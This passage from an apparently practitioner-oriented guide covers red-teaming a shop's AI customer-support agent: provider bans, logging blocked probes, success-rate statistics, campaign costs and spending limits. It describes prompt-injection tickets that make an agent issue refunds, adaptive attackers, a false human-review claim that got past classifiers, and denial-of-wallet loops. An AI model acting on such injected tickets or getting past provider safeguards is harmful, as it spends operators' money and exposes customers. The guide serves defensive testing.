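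Verified customers can also lose access through an administrative fault. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after correcting a technical issue in its verification process, and apologised for what it called its own error. It asked them to reapply but did not guarantee that they would regain access. The fault was in the approval system and is not evidence of how well OpenAI recognises abuse, but it would disrupt a tester with a deadline as much as a block for suspected abuse.

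Reports of mistaken bans are harder to assess. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* describes a user who said OpenAI had banned their account for cyber abuse after they used Codex to reverse-engineer Samsung televisions. OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni replied that nobody should be banned simply for reverse engineering. He called the blocks largely accidental and said the company was fixing the problem.

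His reply is good evidence that OpenAI had blocked some legitimate users. It does not show that this ban was a mistake, because outsiders have only the user's account. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported refusals and safety warnings over similar work. None of these reports involved prompt injection.

### Why the providers are strict

OpenAI mainly argues that attackers and defenders use the same techniques. A company can use a working exploit to find the flaw it needs to repair, but an attacker can use the same exploit to break into the company's systems. The provider sees the request but not the signed agreement that authorizes the test.

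After its agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If that is right, it strengthens the case for keeping strong safeguards on those products. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and they give little information about how many honest users the same safeguards block.

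Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert an approved customer's access to other uses or compel the customer to hand it over. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police clients.

These reasons are strongest where the model would give an attacker real help, as with exploits for critical systems, and weaker for a ticket requesting a $40 refund, which an attacker could write without a model. An automated check still has to classify each request from its text. Providers have good reason to accept some false alarms, because a wrongly blocked tester may lose a week, while a missed attacker can harm people who never consented. Their case would be stronger if they published how many false alarms they cause.

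### Precautions for the shop's accounts

The staging copy's separate key should belong to its own project, labelled as a security test, so that the test's alerts and charges stay apart from the support desk's. OpenAI can still revoke access for the whole organisation, which would cut off the support desk too. If the shop wants a separate organisation for testing, it should tell the provider who owns it and what it is for, and ask in writing whether a restriction there would affect production. It must not use that organisation to carry on after a suspension.

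Safety identifiers should be working in production before anyone tests. Each real customer gets a stable identifier made by hashing, a one-way scrambling that conceals the original name or email address. Each tester should also have one and use it for every probe. OpenAI can then see that the activity comes from one person and can restrict that person instead of the whole account. If the shop reaches models through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to several providers, it should check that the gateway forwards the identifiers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes one that forwards them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Microsoft also uses the user information sent with each request to the models it hosts in a report to its customers on potentially abusive users.

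If the test needs verified access, the shop or its hired team should apply at least a month ahead. Anthropic is already missing its two-week target for Red Team Access, and a refused applicant must wait seven days before reapplying. OpenAI's project settings can take about 15 minutes to take effect, so a tester should check that they work by sending a harmless request before the session.

The shop should also tell the provider about the test through its account manager or support desk. A useful notice gives the organisation and project IDs, the models, the dates and hours, the testers' identifiers, a short summary of the scenarios and a phone number that someone will answer. It should include the attack writer's account if the shop also owns it. None of the providers described here promises in its rules to suspend monitoring in return, and the notice may never reach the team that reviews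 flags, but it gives the shop a dated record to send with an appeal. Someone should watch the account's email address throughout the test. If a warning arrives, the testers should stop and answer it before the next run.

The support desk needs a way to keep working if the provider cuts it off. The closest substitute is the same model through a different host, such as an OpenAI model on Microsoft's or Amazon's service, using an account the shop has opened and tested in advance. The model may behave a little differently there because each host adds its own filters. Switching to a different model is a bigger change, so the shop should not give the new model access to the refund tool until someone has tested it. The simplest fallback is a queue that sends every ticket to the support staff. They should know before testing starts that they may have to answer all the tickets themselves for a week.

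## Recording results when the provider blocks or reroutes probes

If the model provider blocks the late-parcel ticket, the shop loses no money and nobody receives an email. A harness that checks only for those effects will score the run as a failed attack, just as it would if the agent had read the ticket and declined. But the model may never have received the ticket, in which case the run doesn't show how the agent would have handled it.

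Provider blocks can make up a large share of apparent refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports sending 7,664 prompts from public test sets to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's classifier blocked 794 of them, and the model itself refused 790. Counting the blocks as model refusals would roughly double the model's apparent refusal rate.

The provider can also change its filter without notice. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), researchers used five models to sort requests for malicious code. They reached one of the models through a free service, whose filter rejected 123 prompts before the model received them. The paper warns that this number may change as the provider revises its filters. If the shop counts blocks as resistance, its results could become outdated without the shop changing anything.

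### Two questions and the outcomes that answer them

A manager may want to know how safe the whole support desk is today, with the provider's filter in place. An engineer deciding whether the agent should keep its refund tool also needs to know what the agent would do if an attack got past the filter. The harness should log seven outcomes separately, because they count differently for the two questions:

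| Outcome | Whole system today | Agent if the filter fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | Success | Success, if the intended model answered every request |
| Agent refused | Failed attack | Failed attack |
| Agent ignored the attack | Failed attack | Failed attack |
| Provider blocked the request | Failed attack, unless the harm came first | No result, unless the harm came first |
| Answer cut off mid-stream | Depends on what the tools had already done | No result, unless the harm came first |
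| Another model served the request | Counts, if production uses the same fallback | No result |
| Technical error | No result | No result |

A run usually involves several requests to the model, so it can fit more than one row. For example, the provider might block the reply after the refund has gone through. The harness should therefore record what the tools did separately from how the run ended.

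An agent has ignored an attack only if the attack text reached the model and the agent carried on with its ordinary work. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 agent runs. The attack fully succeeded in 5.6% of them, and the agent explicitly refused in 68.4%. In another 21.6%, the outside text reached the model but no full or partial attack followed. The harness has to find the attack text in a request sent to the model before it puts a run in this last group, so a run where the agent never opened the ticket containing the attack does not count.

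Refusals are hard to count because the agent usually writes them as ordinary text. In Jordan, searching for stock phrases gave a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini, while two judging models gave 20.9%. The phrase search overcounted because GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. For Opus 5 the phrase search undercounted, giving 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%. If the support agent apologises and then issues the refund, the harness should record that the agent complied.

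### Where the evidence appears

Providers signal a block in different ways, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, OpenAI's guide to its cybersecurity checks and Google Cloud's *Process blocked responses* show. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* describes a field that gives the version of the Gemini model that answered.

| Event | Anthropic | OpenAI | Gemini on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
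| Block before any answer | *stop_reason* is "refusal" and the content is empty | Error code *cyber_policy* | *promptFeedback* gives the reason and *candidates* is missing |
| Block during or after the answer | "refusal", sometimes after partial text | *cyber_policy* partway through the stream | A candidate with no content and a *finishReason* |
| Another model answered | A *fallback_message* entry in *usage.iterations* | Model name in the request logs | *modelVersion* |

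Monitoring only for errors will miss a block on Claude, and in a batch job a refused request even has the status "succeeded". By default, Inspect, a harness published by UK AISI, keeps the raw exchange with the provider only for the first few calls and for errors, so a tester who wants proof of each block should switch on full logging.

For a customer without zero data retention, OpenAI's *cyber_policy* error can mean that OpenAI had already revoked access, so the probe that received the error may not have caused it. The harness can check by sending a harmless ticket next, and should pause the campaign if that ticket also fails.

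An answer can be incomplete without having been blocked. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a separate code for an answer that filled the model's context window, the limit on how much text the model can handle at once. The harness should log this case as a technical error, along with rate limits and server faults.

Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about how the model's own refusals appear. *Handle streaming refusals* says they arrive as ordinary text. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, say these refusals carry the same "refusal" marker as a classifier block, and that a category field identifies the classifier. But Anthropic's current guide to fallback allows that field to be empty for a classifier block too, so when it is empty, the harness should log the source of the refusal as unknown.

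Rerouting is easy to miss in a long conversation. After a Claude conversation falls back to a substitute model, Anthropic may send later requests straight to that model for about an hour, without the usual marker in the answer's content. Anthropic identifies a conversation by a hash of its opening text, so a new run that starts with the same ticket might also go to the substitute. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking *usage.iterations* on every response. If the shop wants to test only the agent, it can also turn fallback off, so that the provider returns a refusal instead of another model's answer.

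A rerouted request can appear to succeed. In the Hacker News discussion *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), one user's log shows the status "completed" and no error, and only the model name indicates the switch. In a February update to OpenAI's Codex software, Matin (2026) added a warning that appears when the model named in the response differs from the one requested. A harness can make the same comparison.

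Some interventions may leave no trace. A provider can replace the model's answer with a prepared message, and *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) could only estimate which refusals were prepared messages. Identical wording in answers to unrelated probes suggests one. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, a refused turn can carry the ordinary "end_turn" marker, and the field that would explain the refusal can be empty. The harness needs an "unknown" label for runs like these, and someone should read a sample of the transcripts.

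### Four hundred runs

Suppose the shop runs 16 scenarios 25 times each, for a total of 400 runs. The provider blocks 60 runs and reroutes 20 to another model. The other 320 reach the intended model, and the attack succeeds in 16 of them. No attack succeeds in the rerouted runs or before a block.

The attack success rate is 4% for the whole system (16 of 400 runs) and 5% among the runs that reached the intended model (16 of 320). The shop could see a different rate if the filter failed and the intended model received all 400 attacks. That rate would be (16 + 80*q*) / 400, where *q* is the share of the 80 unmeasured attacks that would have succeeded. It lies between 4%, if none would have succeeded, and 24%, if all would have. It equals 5% only if *q* is also 5%.

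*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports the same kind of range for a different gap in the data, attacks that the grading model refused to score. Of 197 unscored attempts using fluently worded attacks, 152 had succeeded. Counting all 197 as failures would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence, so failure is a poor default for a missing result.

The 4% to 24% range covers only the uncertainty from the missing runs. Chance variation among the 320 measured runs adds more, and how much depends on how many runs the shop can afford.

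### Why blocked runs are unlikely to be a random sample

A filter blocks probes based on their content. In *Code as a Weapon*, 115 of the 123 blocked prompts came from one collection. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harness on biology tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, and nearly all refused routine research more often than tasks with a concealed hazard. They think the filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen". The shop's 60 blocks could similarly fall almost entirely on three bluntly worded scenarios, in which case the 5% figure would describe the other thirteen.

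It is hard to know which way this skews the result. The agent might have refused the blunt attacks anyway, which would make *q* lower than 5%. Checks on the model's output probably have the opposite effect, because they are most likely to stop runs where the agent has begun to obey. For example, if the provider cuts off a tool call while the agent is filling in customers' details, the harness misses an attack that would probably have succeeded.

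Retrying a blocked probe until it gets through does not solve the problem, because scenarios that need many retries get more chances than the others. A retry may succeed, since a filter can be inconsistent about the same prompt. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that one provider's filter passed a prompt twice and then blocked it ten times in a row. The harness should keep the blocked attempt in the record and label the retry.

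### Suspensions and comparisons between providers

If the provider suspends the account after run 300, the last 100 runs are missing data, not failed attacks. A harness that works through the scenarios in order would have no results for four of the 16. Shuffling the runs in advance would leave roughly 19 results for each scenario.

Runs shortly before a suspension may already differ from the early ones. OpenAI says that, for some models, a high volume of risky requests can lead to extra checks on every later request from the account, even harmless ones. The harness should log the order and time of each run, and repeat a few fixed tickets at the start and end of each session to reveal any change. Once the provider restores access, the shop should report the remaining runs as a separate batch, since the filter or the model may have changed.

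Counting only written refusals can also reverse a comparison between two providers' models. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, Jordan found that Opus 5 refused 6.2% of prompts in writing and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 9.9%. Anthropic's classifier blocked another 17.4% of the prompts, so Opus 5's total was 23.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol's total would be only 21% even if all 146 prompts that OpenAI blocked across the test sets had been in OR-Bench-Hard.

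A shop choosing between two models should therefore compare the whole-system rates first. To compare the agents themselves, it can limit the comparison to attacks that reached both models. This is fairer, but it leaves out every attack that either filter caught, so it shows little about how the agents would handle obvious attacks.

### Testing with the safeguards on and off

The best way to narrow the range is to run the same attacks without the filter. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave government testers configurations ranging from completely unprotected models to models with full safeguards. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to get past each layer of defence. Anthropic also supplied "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse, so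 that testers could measure the model's capabilities and score harmful output more precisely.

The testers could also see the classifiers' scores, which told them more than a plain block would because they could check whether a change in wording brought the attack closer to getting through. They found that a false claim of human review could get text past the classifiers entirely, and one of their jailbreaks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. Anthropic does not compare these results with those of testers who lacked such access, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

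Few shops will get the same arrangement, but a shop can still ask its provider for a test configuration and switch off its own filters in staging. Suppose the provider agrees and the shop reruns the 80 unmeasured attacks with the filter and fallback off. If 16 succeed, the estimate for the agent alone becomes 32 out of 400, or 8%, instead of a range from 4% to 24%. The whole-system figure remains 4%, because real customers' tickets still pass through the filter. Verified access only partly substitutes for a test configuration, because some safeguards stay on.

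### What a report must state

For each figure, the report should show which of the two questions it answers and how many runs it is based on. It should list all seven outcomes, and any unknowns, for every scenario, because a total can hide three scenarios that the provider blocked completely. It should also include the exact model, the provider or cloud host, the dates, the fallback setting, any safeguards that were off, and any warnings, suspensions and retries.

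A report needs to state which runs its denominator includes, because researchers choose differently. Wintermute and colleagues count runs that produced no usable output as not blocked, and 509 of their 5,136 runs produced no scored verdict. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) counts a block by Microsoft's filter as a refusal but flags it separately, so readers can recalculate the rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends keeping each request's result, along with the scoring model's version, instructions and success threshold.

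For the 400 runs, the shop could write: "Sixteen attacks succeeded, or 4% of all runs and 5% of the 320 that reached the intended model. The provider blocked 60 runs and sent 20 to another model. Had all 400 reached the intended model, the success rate could have been from 4% to 24%."

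## What a test campaign costs and how to limit it

Chance variation in the shop's 400-run test would shrink if the shop ran more tests, but it pays for every run. The bill for a whole campaign is:

campaign cost = (scenarios × runs per scenario × agent's model charge per run) + attacking model + scoring model + paid tools + staff time + clean-up

The model charge per run depends heavily on the length of the conversation. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so each new request normally includes the whole conversation so far. Call the starting context *b* tokens. It consists of the shop's instructions, the tool definitions and the ticket. Each turn, meaning one request and the model's answer, then adds *a* tokens, made up of the answer and the result of any tool call. Turn number *t* sends *b* + *a*(*t* − 1) tokens, so a run of *T* turns sends a total of

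*Tb* + *aT*(*T* − 1)/2 input tokens.

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Persistent Billable State* for tool results that stay in the conversation. They add that letting the provider store the history doesn't necessarily avoid the charge, because the old text can still count as input.

Suppose the support agent starts with 4,000 input tokens, adds 1,500 per turn, and produces 400 output tokens in each of 10 turns. The run uses 40,000 + 67,500 = 107,500 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had a list price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the run costs $0.43 + $0.08 = $0.51. Forty scenarios of 300 runs each would cost $6,120, not counting the other cost items. The earlier test of 400 runs would cost $204, just over the $200 limit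 in the sample rules of engagement.

A run of 20 turns costs $1.62, more than three times as much as a run of 10. At 50 turns, the length that *Human-on-the-Bridge* used in its 470 trials, the same agent would cost $8.55 per run. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of scientific judgment, similarly reports that raising the limit on an agent's messages from 15 to 30 or 50 often made token use grow faster than the limit did.

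### Caching, cheaper models and the rest of the bill

Prompt caching reduces the cost of resending the history. The provider keeps a processed copy of the start of a prompt, and a later request that begins with the same text pays a lower price for that part. In the ten-turn run, 17,500 tokens are new when the application first sends them, and the other 90,000 are repeats. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens on Opus 5.5 and reading it back costs $0.20. The table assumes that every repeat is a cache hit:

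| Agent's model | One run | 12,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | $0.51 | $6,120 |
| Opus 5.5 with caching | $0.19 | $2,226 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $0.26 | $3,060 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with caching | $0.09 | $1,113 |
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.01 | $153 |

Real savings will be smaller if a slow tool lets the cache expire, or if the application changes the text by putting the current time at the top of every prompt. The shop should look up the current prices and check the cache figures in the first few responses before it relies on the savings.

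If production uses Opus 5.5, the Haiku row is useful only for a rehearsal, where the shop runs the whole campaign once for $153 to find faults in the harness.

Anthropic also halves the token price for requests sent in batches that it answers later. An agent needs each answer before it can send the next request, so batches suit the scoring model better, because it reads finished transcripts. With caching off, and with staff time at an assumed $100 an hour, the full budget might be:

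| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's model | 12,000 runs on Opus 5.5 | $6,120 |
| Attacking model | One new draft per run on Opus 5.5, with 6,000 tokens in and 1,000 out | $528 |
| Scoring model | One reading per run on Sonnet 5.5 in batches, with 20,000 tokens in and 300 out | $258 |
| Paid tools | None in staging | $0 |
| Watching the runs | 40 hours | $4,000 |
| Reading transcripts | 600 transcripts at six minutes each | $6,000 |
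| Clean-up | 8 hours | $800 |
| Total | | $17,706 |

The budget excludes the cost of building the staging copy and the harness. Caching cuts the agent's model charge by nearly two-thirds but would cut the total by only 22%, because staff time makes up about 60% of the budget.

Careless scoring can be expensive. Having Opus 5.5 read each transcript three times at full price would cost $3,096, twelve times the figure in the table. In many scenarios, the shop doesn't need a scoring model because the harness can check the stub's record for a refund call. Charges for paid tools can also add up outside staging. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches for the web search it runs, plus the cost of the tokens in the results.

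### How many runs are enough

An attack with success rate *p* fails in all of *n* independent runs with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the true rate after *n* runs without a success, and call this the rule of three. Zhang and colleagues apply it to one of their defences, which raised no false alarms in 210 harmless scenarios, and put the upper bound on its false-alarm rate at 1.4%.

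For the shop, 25 clean runs put the bound at about 11%, and 300 put it at about 1%. At 51 cents a run, lowering the bound for one scenario to 1% costs $153, and lowering it to 0.1% costs $1,530.

A 1% bound may not be reassuring for an agent that reads tickets from strangers all day, since an attack that succeeds 1% of the time would probably work at least once if sent in 100 tickets. The bound can also be wrong. If the true rate were 1% in all forty scenarios, about two of them would still show no successes in 300 runs each.

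Blocked and rerouted runs don't count towards the 300 when the shop is measuring the agent itself. If a fifth of runs are lost that way, as in the 400-run example, the shop has to pay for 375.

Adaptive attackers weaken the inference much more. *AutoPI* (2026), an automated attacker for prompt injection, gives its attack-writing model the last 10 failed versions of a line and a scoring model's comments on why they failed, so attempt 200 is a different attack from attempt 1 and probably a better one. After 300 clean runs of an unchanged late-parcel ticket, the shop has a bound for that ticket only and has learned little about an attacker who reads each reply and rewrites the ticket. CAISI's new attacks did far better than the stock ones.

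Making 300 attempts with the adaptive attacker doesn't solve this, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. Only whole searches, each started from scratch, are independent. If a search takes 50 attempts, it costs $25.50 in agent charges, and 300 searches for one scenario would cost $7,650. Few shops will pay that for each of forty scenarios. A shop can instead run a handful of searches and report what they found, how many attempts each made and what they cost, without claiming a bound.

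The tester should also report what the attacker could see. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents*, a guide to an open-source testing tool, describes giving the attacker a summary of the agent's internal steps, including which tools the agent called and which guardrail stopped the attack. The tool does this by default once the tester turns on tracing for the attacks. A stranger using the contact form can't see these steps, so this is a harder test than most real attackers could mount. The extra information helps find weaknesses, but it makes the success rate a poor predictor of how often real attacks would succeed.

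### What others have paid

Published costs run from a few dollars to more than $10,000. The figures here cover only model charges, not staff time, which is the largest item in the shop's budget.

Automated attacks are often cheap. *T-MAP* (2026) searches for prompts that lead tool-using agents into harmful actions. With GPT-5 mini as the target, most of its test environments cost under $5, but one with file tools cost $13.67 because its tool descriptions and runs were longer. The choice of target affects the cost more than the attack method does. In a separate comparison of target models, running the target cost from $1.47 for an open-weight model to $20.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

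*Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports about $20 in fees for developing its attacker, PIMiner, not counting work done through a Claude Code subscription. Without the subscription, the attacking model would have been the main cost. The paper estimates that rival methods, which learn from about 10,000 queries to the target, can cost more than $100 on models such as GPT-5.

*AutoRISE* (2026) attacked models without tools, and its two campaigns cost a total of $115.85. Three models scored every sample and accounted for 54% to 72% of the spending.

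Ordinary evaluations of agents give a better idea of the cost per run. *ShellBench* (2026) puts one attempt at an everyday task at $0.19 for GPT-6.1 Sol, $0.83 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $1.10 for GPT-6 Astra, excluding grading. The shop's 51 cents is within that range. The cost also depends on the software around the model. In OpenClaw, the framework from "Agents of Chaos", an attempt cost $0.33 with Sol and $1.94 with Astra. These are estimates based on token counts, list prices and some guesses about caching.

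Larger evaluations cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of roughly $800 for one agent on eight benchmarks, and *EarlyEval* (2026) cites more than $2,200 for running the most expensive model once on one set of programming tasks. The experiments in *Proof of Time* cost $11,364 in total.

Some published cost totals don't match the figures behind them. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test with about 1,000 runs for each of seven agents, estimates its total cost at $1,500, but its own token counts and prices give about $2,430. For GPT-4.1 alone, the paper reports $400, while the same calculation gives $875. Teams that budget from a published total should first recalculate it from the token counts and prices.

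Comparing attackers by number of attempts can also mislead. *AutoPI* converts the work of several attackers into seconds of graphics processor time. On one benchmark, an *AutoPI* attempt took 0.6 seconds and a PIMiner attempt took 14.4, so the same money buys 24 times as many *AutoPI* attempts. If a hired team offers the shop "1,000 attacks", the shop should ask what each attempt involves.

### Tests in which the bill is the damage

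The "Denial of Cash" attacks that Dehghantanha lists are also called denial of wallet and consumption attacks. If a ticket sends the support agent into a 200-turn loop, the earlier formula gives 30.65 million input tokens and a cost of about $124 without caching, 244 times that of an ordinary run. Repeating the run 25 times would cost about $3,100.

Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of attack with a compromised outside tool that returns a plausible but heavily padded answer and suggests another call. The agent's software keeps the padding in the conversation, and the operator pays for it again on every later turn. The 69 attack sessions they could price cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while the most expensive harmless session cost $0.025. They ran their live tests under limits on turns and spending, so an attack without those limits could cost more than $3.40.

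The shop's customers can write very long tickets, though they don't control its tools. A ticket with 100,000 tokens of padding, sent on each of ten turns, adds a million input tokens, or $4. A limit on ticket length would prevent this at almost no cost.

The agent may appear to work normally during such an attack. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes malicious tool messages that make an agent run long chains of calls but still let it finish the task correctly. *Clawdrain* (2026) examines attacks hidden in reusable agent instructions from a third party. A harness that scores only the final answer would miss both, so it should also compare each run's cost with the cost of ordinary tickets. It should look for signs other than cost too, since the nine-day loop in "Agents of Chaos" cost almost nothing.

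These tests should have their own budget and permission, because the sample rules of engagement forbid them. The shop can do most of the testing by replacing the real model with a short script that always requests another tool call and reports invented token counts. If the shop's spending limit stops the script, the limit works, at least for a single run. The shop can then test the real agent with a limit of $2 per run, so 25 runs would cost about $50 at most. A run that reaches the limit counts as a successful attack.

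### How spending limits fail

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, from public reports on 21 software projects. One user lost about $2,150, and another spent $235 in four days because of a fault in Claude Code. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented the overrun before a user had paid for it. The organisation or person running the agent bore the cost. Khan searched for reports of this problem, so the collection shows how budgets fail but not how often.

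| Limit | What it controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Turn cap | Requests per run | Says nothing about the size of each request |
| Output-token cap | Length of each answer | Leaves the input uncapped |
| Dollar budget in the harness | Spending per run and per campaign | Depends on when and how the harness counts |
| Provider's spend alert | Nothing | Somebody has to see it and act |
| Provider's hard limit | Monthly spending | Can stop the support desk |
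| Rate limit | Speed of spending | Never ends a slow loop |

Khan tested several of these on an agent stuck in a retry loop. Caps on the number of calls let spending reach as much as 1,395% of a dollar limit. That limit was about half a cent, so a single call could exceed it many times over, and the shop should expect a lower ratio. Khan also reports that providers bill for the hidden text some reasoning models produce before they answer, even where an output cap doesn't cover it.

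A dollar budget is better, but many programs check it only after each call, which allows one call too many. Parallel runs are worse, because if fifty of them read the same counter while it shows $1 left, all fifty may go ahead. In Khan's experiment, a shared counter without a lock overspent in all 30 trials, and one with a lock never did. The safest method is to reserve the most a call could cost before making it, and to block the call if the remaining budget is too small. Khan's software does this, but by default it reserves four to six times the actual cost, so it can block calls while much of the budget is unspent. He also found that four lines of ordinary Python worked equally well for a single agent, so the shop doesn't need special software.

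*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that existing defences rely too much on coarse limits, and it counts input and output tokens across every model call. The harness should count tokens this way for the agent, the attacking model and the scoring model.

Any fixed spending limit will sometimes stop legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 legitimate tasks with a limit of $0.10 each, and the limit cut off nine of them. When they released a few more cents after the agent had verifiably made progress, it completed 22 tasks instead of 13. They tested only one model. A $1 limit for the shop's ten-turn run leaves room for about 15 turns. If the limit ends a run before any harm occurs, the harness should record no result.

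If the harness logs spending during a run, the tester can also see how much of the budget an attack needs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses a dollar limit as the main control on security agents, so readers can see the success rate at any lower budget. The shop could likewise see whether an attack needs 20 cents of the agent's time or the full dollar.

The provider's limits are a backstop if the harness fails. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes an alert, which sends a notice while requests continue, from a hard limit, which returns an error once spending reaches the set amount. Enforcement lags a little, so the final bill can slightly exceed that amount. Old settings and advice may be unreliable. The forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* quotes earlier wording under which a project's monthly budget only sent alerts.

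OpenAI lets customers set a hard spending limit for one project or for the whole organisation. The test project should have its own limit, but its spending also counts towards the organisation's limit. If the organisation has a limit of $5,000 and the support desk normally uses $3,500 a month, a test project with a limit of $2,000 could take the support desk offline before the month ends. The limits reset monthly, so a campaign that runs from late October into November could spend its $2,000 twice.

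Rate limits control how quickly a customer can use the service and are separate from spending controls, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*. Even with a limit of 100,000 input tokens a minute, a loop that starts when the testers leave at 16:00 on Friday could use 396 million tokens by 10:00 on Monday, which would cost $1,584 at Opus 5.5's price without caching. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* shows how to set rate limits and alerts for a project in a configuration file, but neither would stop that loop.

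### Spending less without learning less

The shop could start with 25 runs of each of the forty scenarios, for $510, and fix whatever succeeds. A fix changes the agent, so earlier clean runs are evidence only about the old version. After the fixes, the shop should therefore repeat the 25 runs of each scenario, for another $510, and then give 300 new runs to the ten scenarios that would do the most harm, for $1,530. This plan costs $2,550, compared with $6,120 for 300 runs of every scenario. The report has to say that the bound for the other thirty scenarios is about 11% at best.

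Stopping a scenario as soon as an attack works also saves money, but it inflates the measured success rate. If the tester stops at the first success and reports one divided by the number of runs, the reported rate for an attack that works 5% of the time will average about 16%. For scenarios stopped this way, the tester should report the run on which the attack worked and leave out the percentage.

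A harness can also end individual runs early. *EarlyEval* predicts from the first part of a run whether the agent will complete its task, and reports large savings with little change in the ranking of agents. But it was built for benchmarks of ordinary work, where a wrong prediction only slightly shifts a score. In a security test, stopping early could miss the harm, for example when a run looks harmless for eight turns and the agent issues the refund on the ninth. Ending a run once the harm has occurred is safer. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* studies how to compare agents on fewer tasks, but a scenario that adds nothing to a ranking could still be the only one that exposes the customers' details.

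Cheap screening has the same weakness. Promptfoo suggests testing parts of an agent separately, such as the step that chooses a tool. One such request costs the shop about 2 cents instead of 51, and it may show immediately that the agent chooses the refund tool, but it can't reveal an attack that builds up over several turns. Screening on a cheaper model can also miss attacks, because different models are vulnerable to different attacks. An attack that succeeds in either kind of screening is a good reason to run the full scenario, which may still be worth running if the attack fails.

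### When an outsider sends the probes

When an outsider tests the live support agent, the shop pays for every ticket the agent reads, even if the shop never agreed to the test, while the outsider pays only for their own tools. Three hundred tickets at 51 cents each cost the shop $153, which it may never notice. At the same rate, the 272,000 attempts in Gray Swan's competition would have cost it about $139,000.

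A shop that invites outsiders to test its agent should give each of them a separate login to a staging copy, with a daily limit on runs or dollars, and publish that limit in the programme's rules. If it hires a team, the contract should specify who pays when the campaign goes over budget, including for runs repeated because the team's harness failed.

Uninvited outsiders will not read any rules, so the shop needs limits on the live agent itself: a maximum ticket length, a maximum number of tickets per customer per hour, and a spending limit per ticket, after which the support staff take over the conversation. An attacker can get around the limit per customer by opening many accounts, so the shop also needs an alert to an engineer when a daily total is reached. An automatic shutdown at that point would let anyone disable the support desk by sending enough tickets.

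## When to test the live system, and how to do it

The limits on ticket length and spending are meant to protect the live support agent, but so far the shop has tested only the staging copy. Testers commonly start in staging, and some practitioners' checklists forbid attacks on live systems altogether. Official guidance is less strict, and EU law requires some financial firms to test their live systems.

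### Who lays down the staging-first rule

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, comes closest to requiring that agents be tested in staging first. Its *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* tells customers to build an isolated copy of the agent with its own credentials, tools and memory. It lists "Running penetration tests directly against production agentic systems without scope controls" as a mistake, which leaves room for live tests with proper controls. AWS's reason is that an agent under attack takes real actions, such as sending an email, but it gives no figures on how often live tests cause damage.

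By contrast, Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, treats a staging or development environment as a fallback for when testing the live system is difficult. In its March 2025 guide to red teaming, it warns that results from these environments may differ from those in production. It also warns that live tests can slow the service, interfere with its defences, and degrade a system that learns from its inputs.

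OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance. *AI security testing*, from its AI Exchange project, recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as production, and running the tests regularly, "at least before deployment". An accurate staging copy of the live system meets these conditions.

OWASP's GenAI Security Project goes further towards live testing. The last phase of its 2025 guide covers how AI components interact in production, according to Resilient Cyber. SoftwareSeni's *OWASP AI Testing Guide* reports that OWASP objected, in an April 2026 document, to treating red teaming as a gate before release. The project's new eight-phase manual was still open for public comment in July (NeuralTrust, 2026), so its advice may change.

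The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says red teaming of agents should be continuous and cover whole workflows. In a general guide to security testing from 2008, NIST, the US standards agency, asks planners to weigh testing production systems against testing similarly configured copies. NIST also asks for measurements under conditions similar to deployment in its AI Risk Management Framework.

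| Source | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | An isolated copy for attacks on agents | Advice to customers |
| Japan AISI | Live or staging, depending on the impact | Government advice |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Production's configuration, tested at least before deployment | Community advice |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Continuous tests of whole workflows | Industry advice |
| NIST | Conditions similar to deployment | Voluntary framework |
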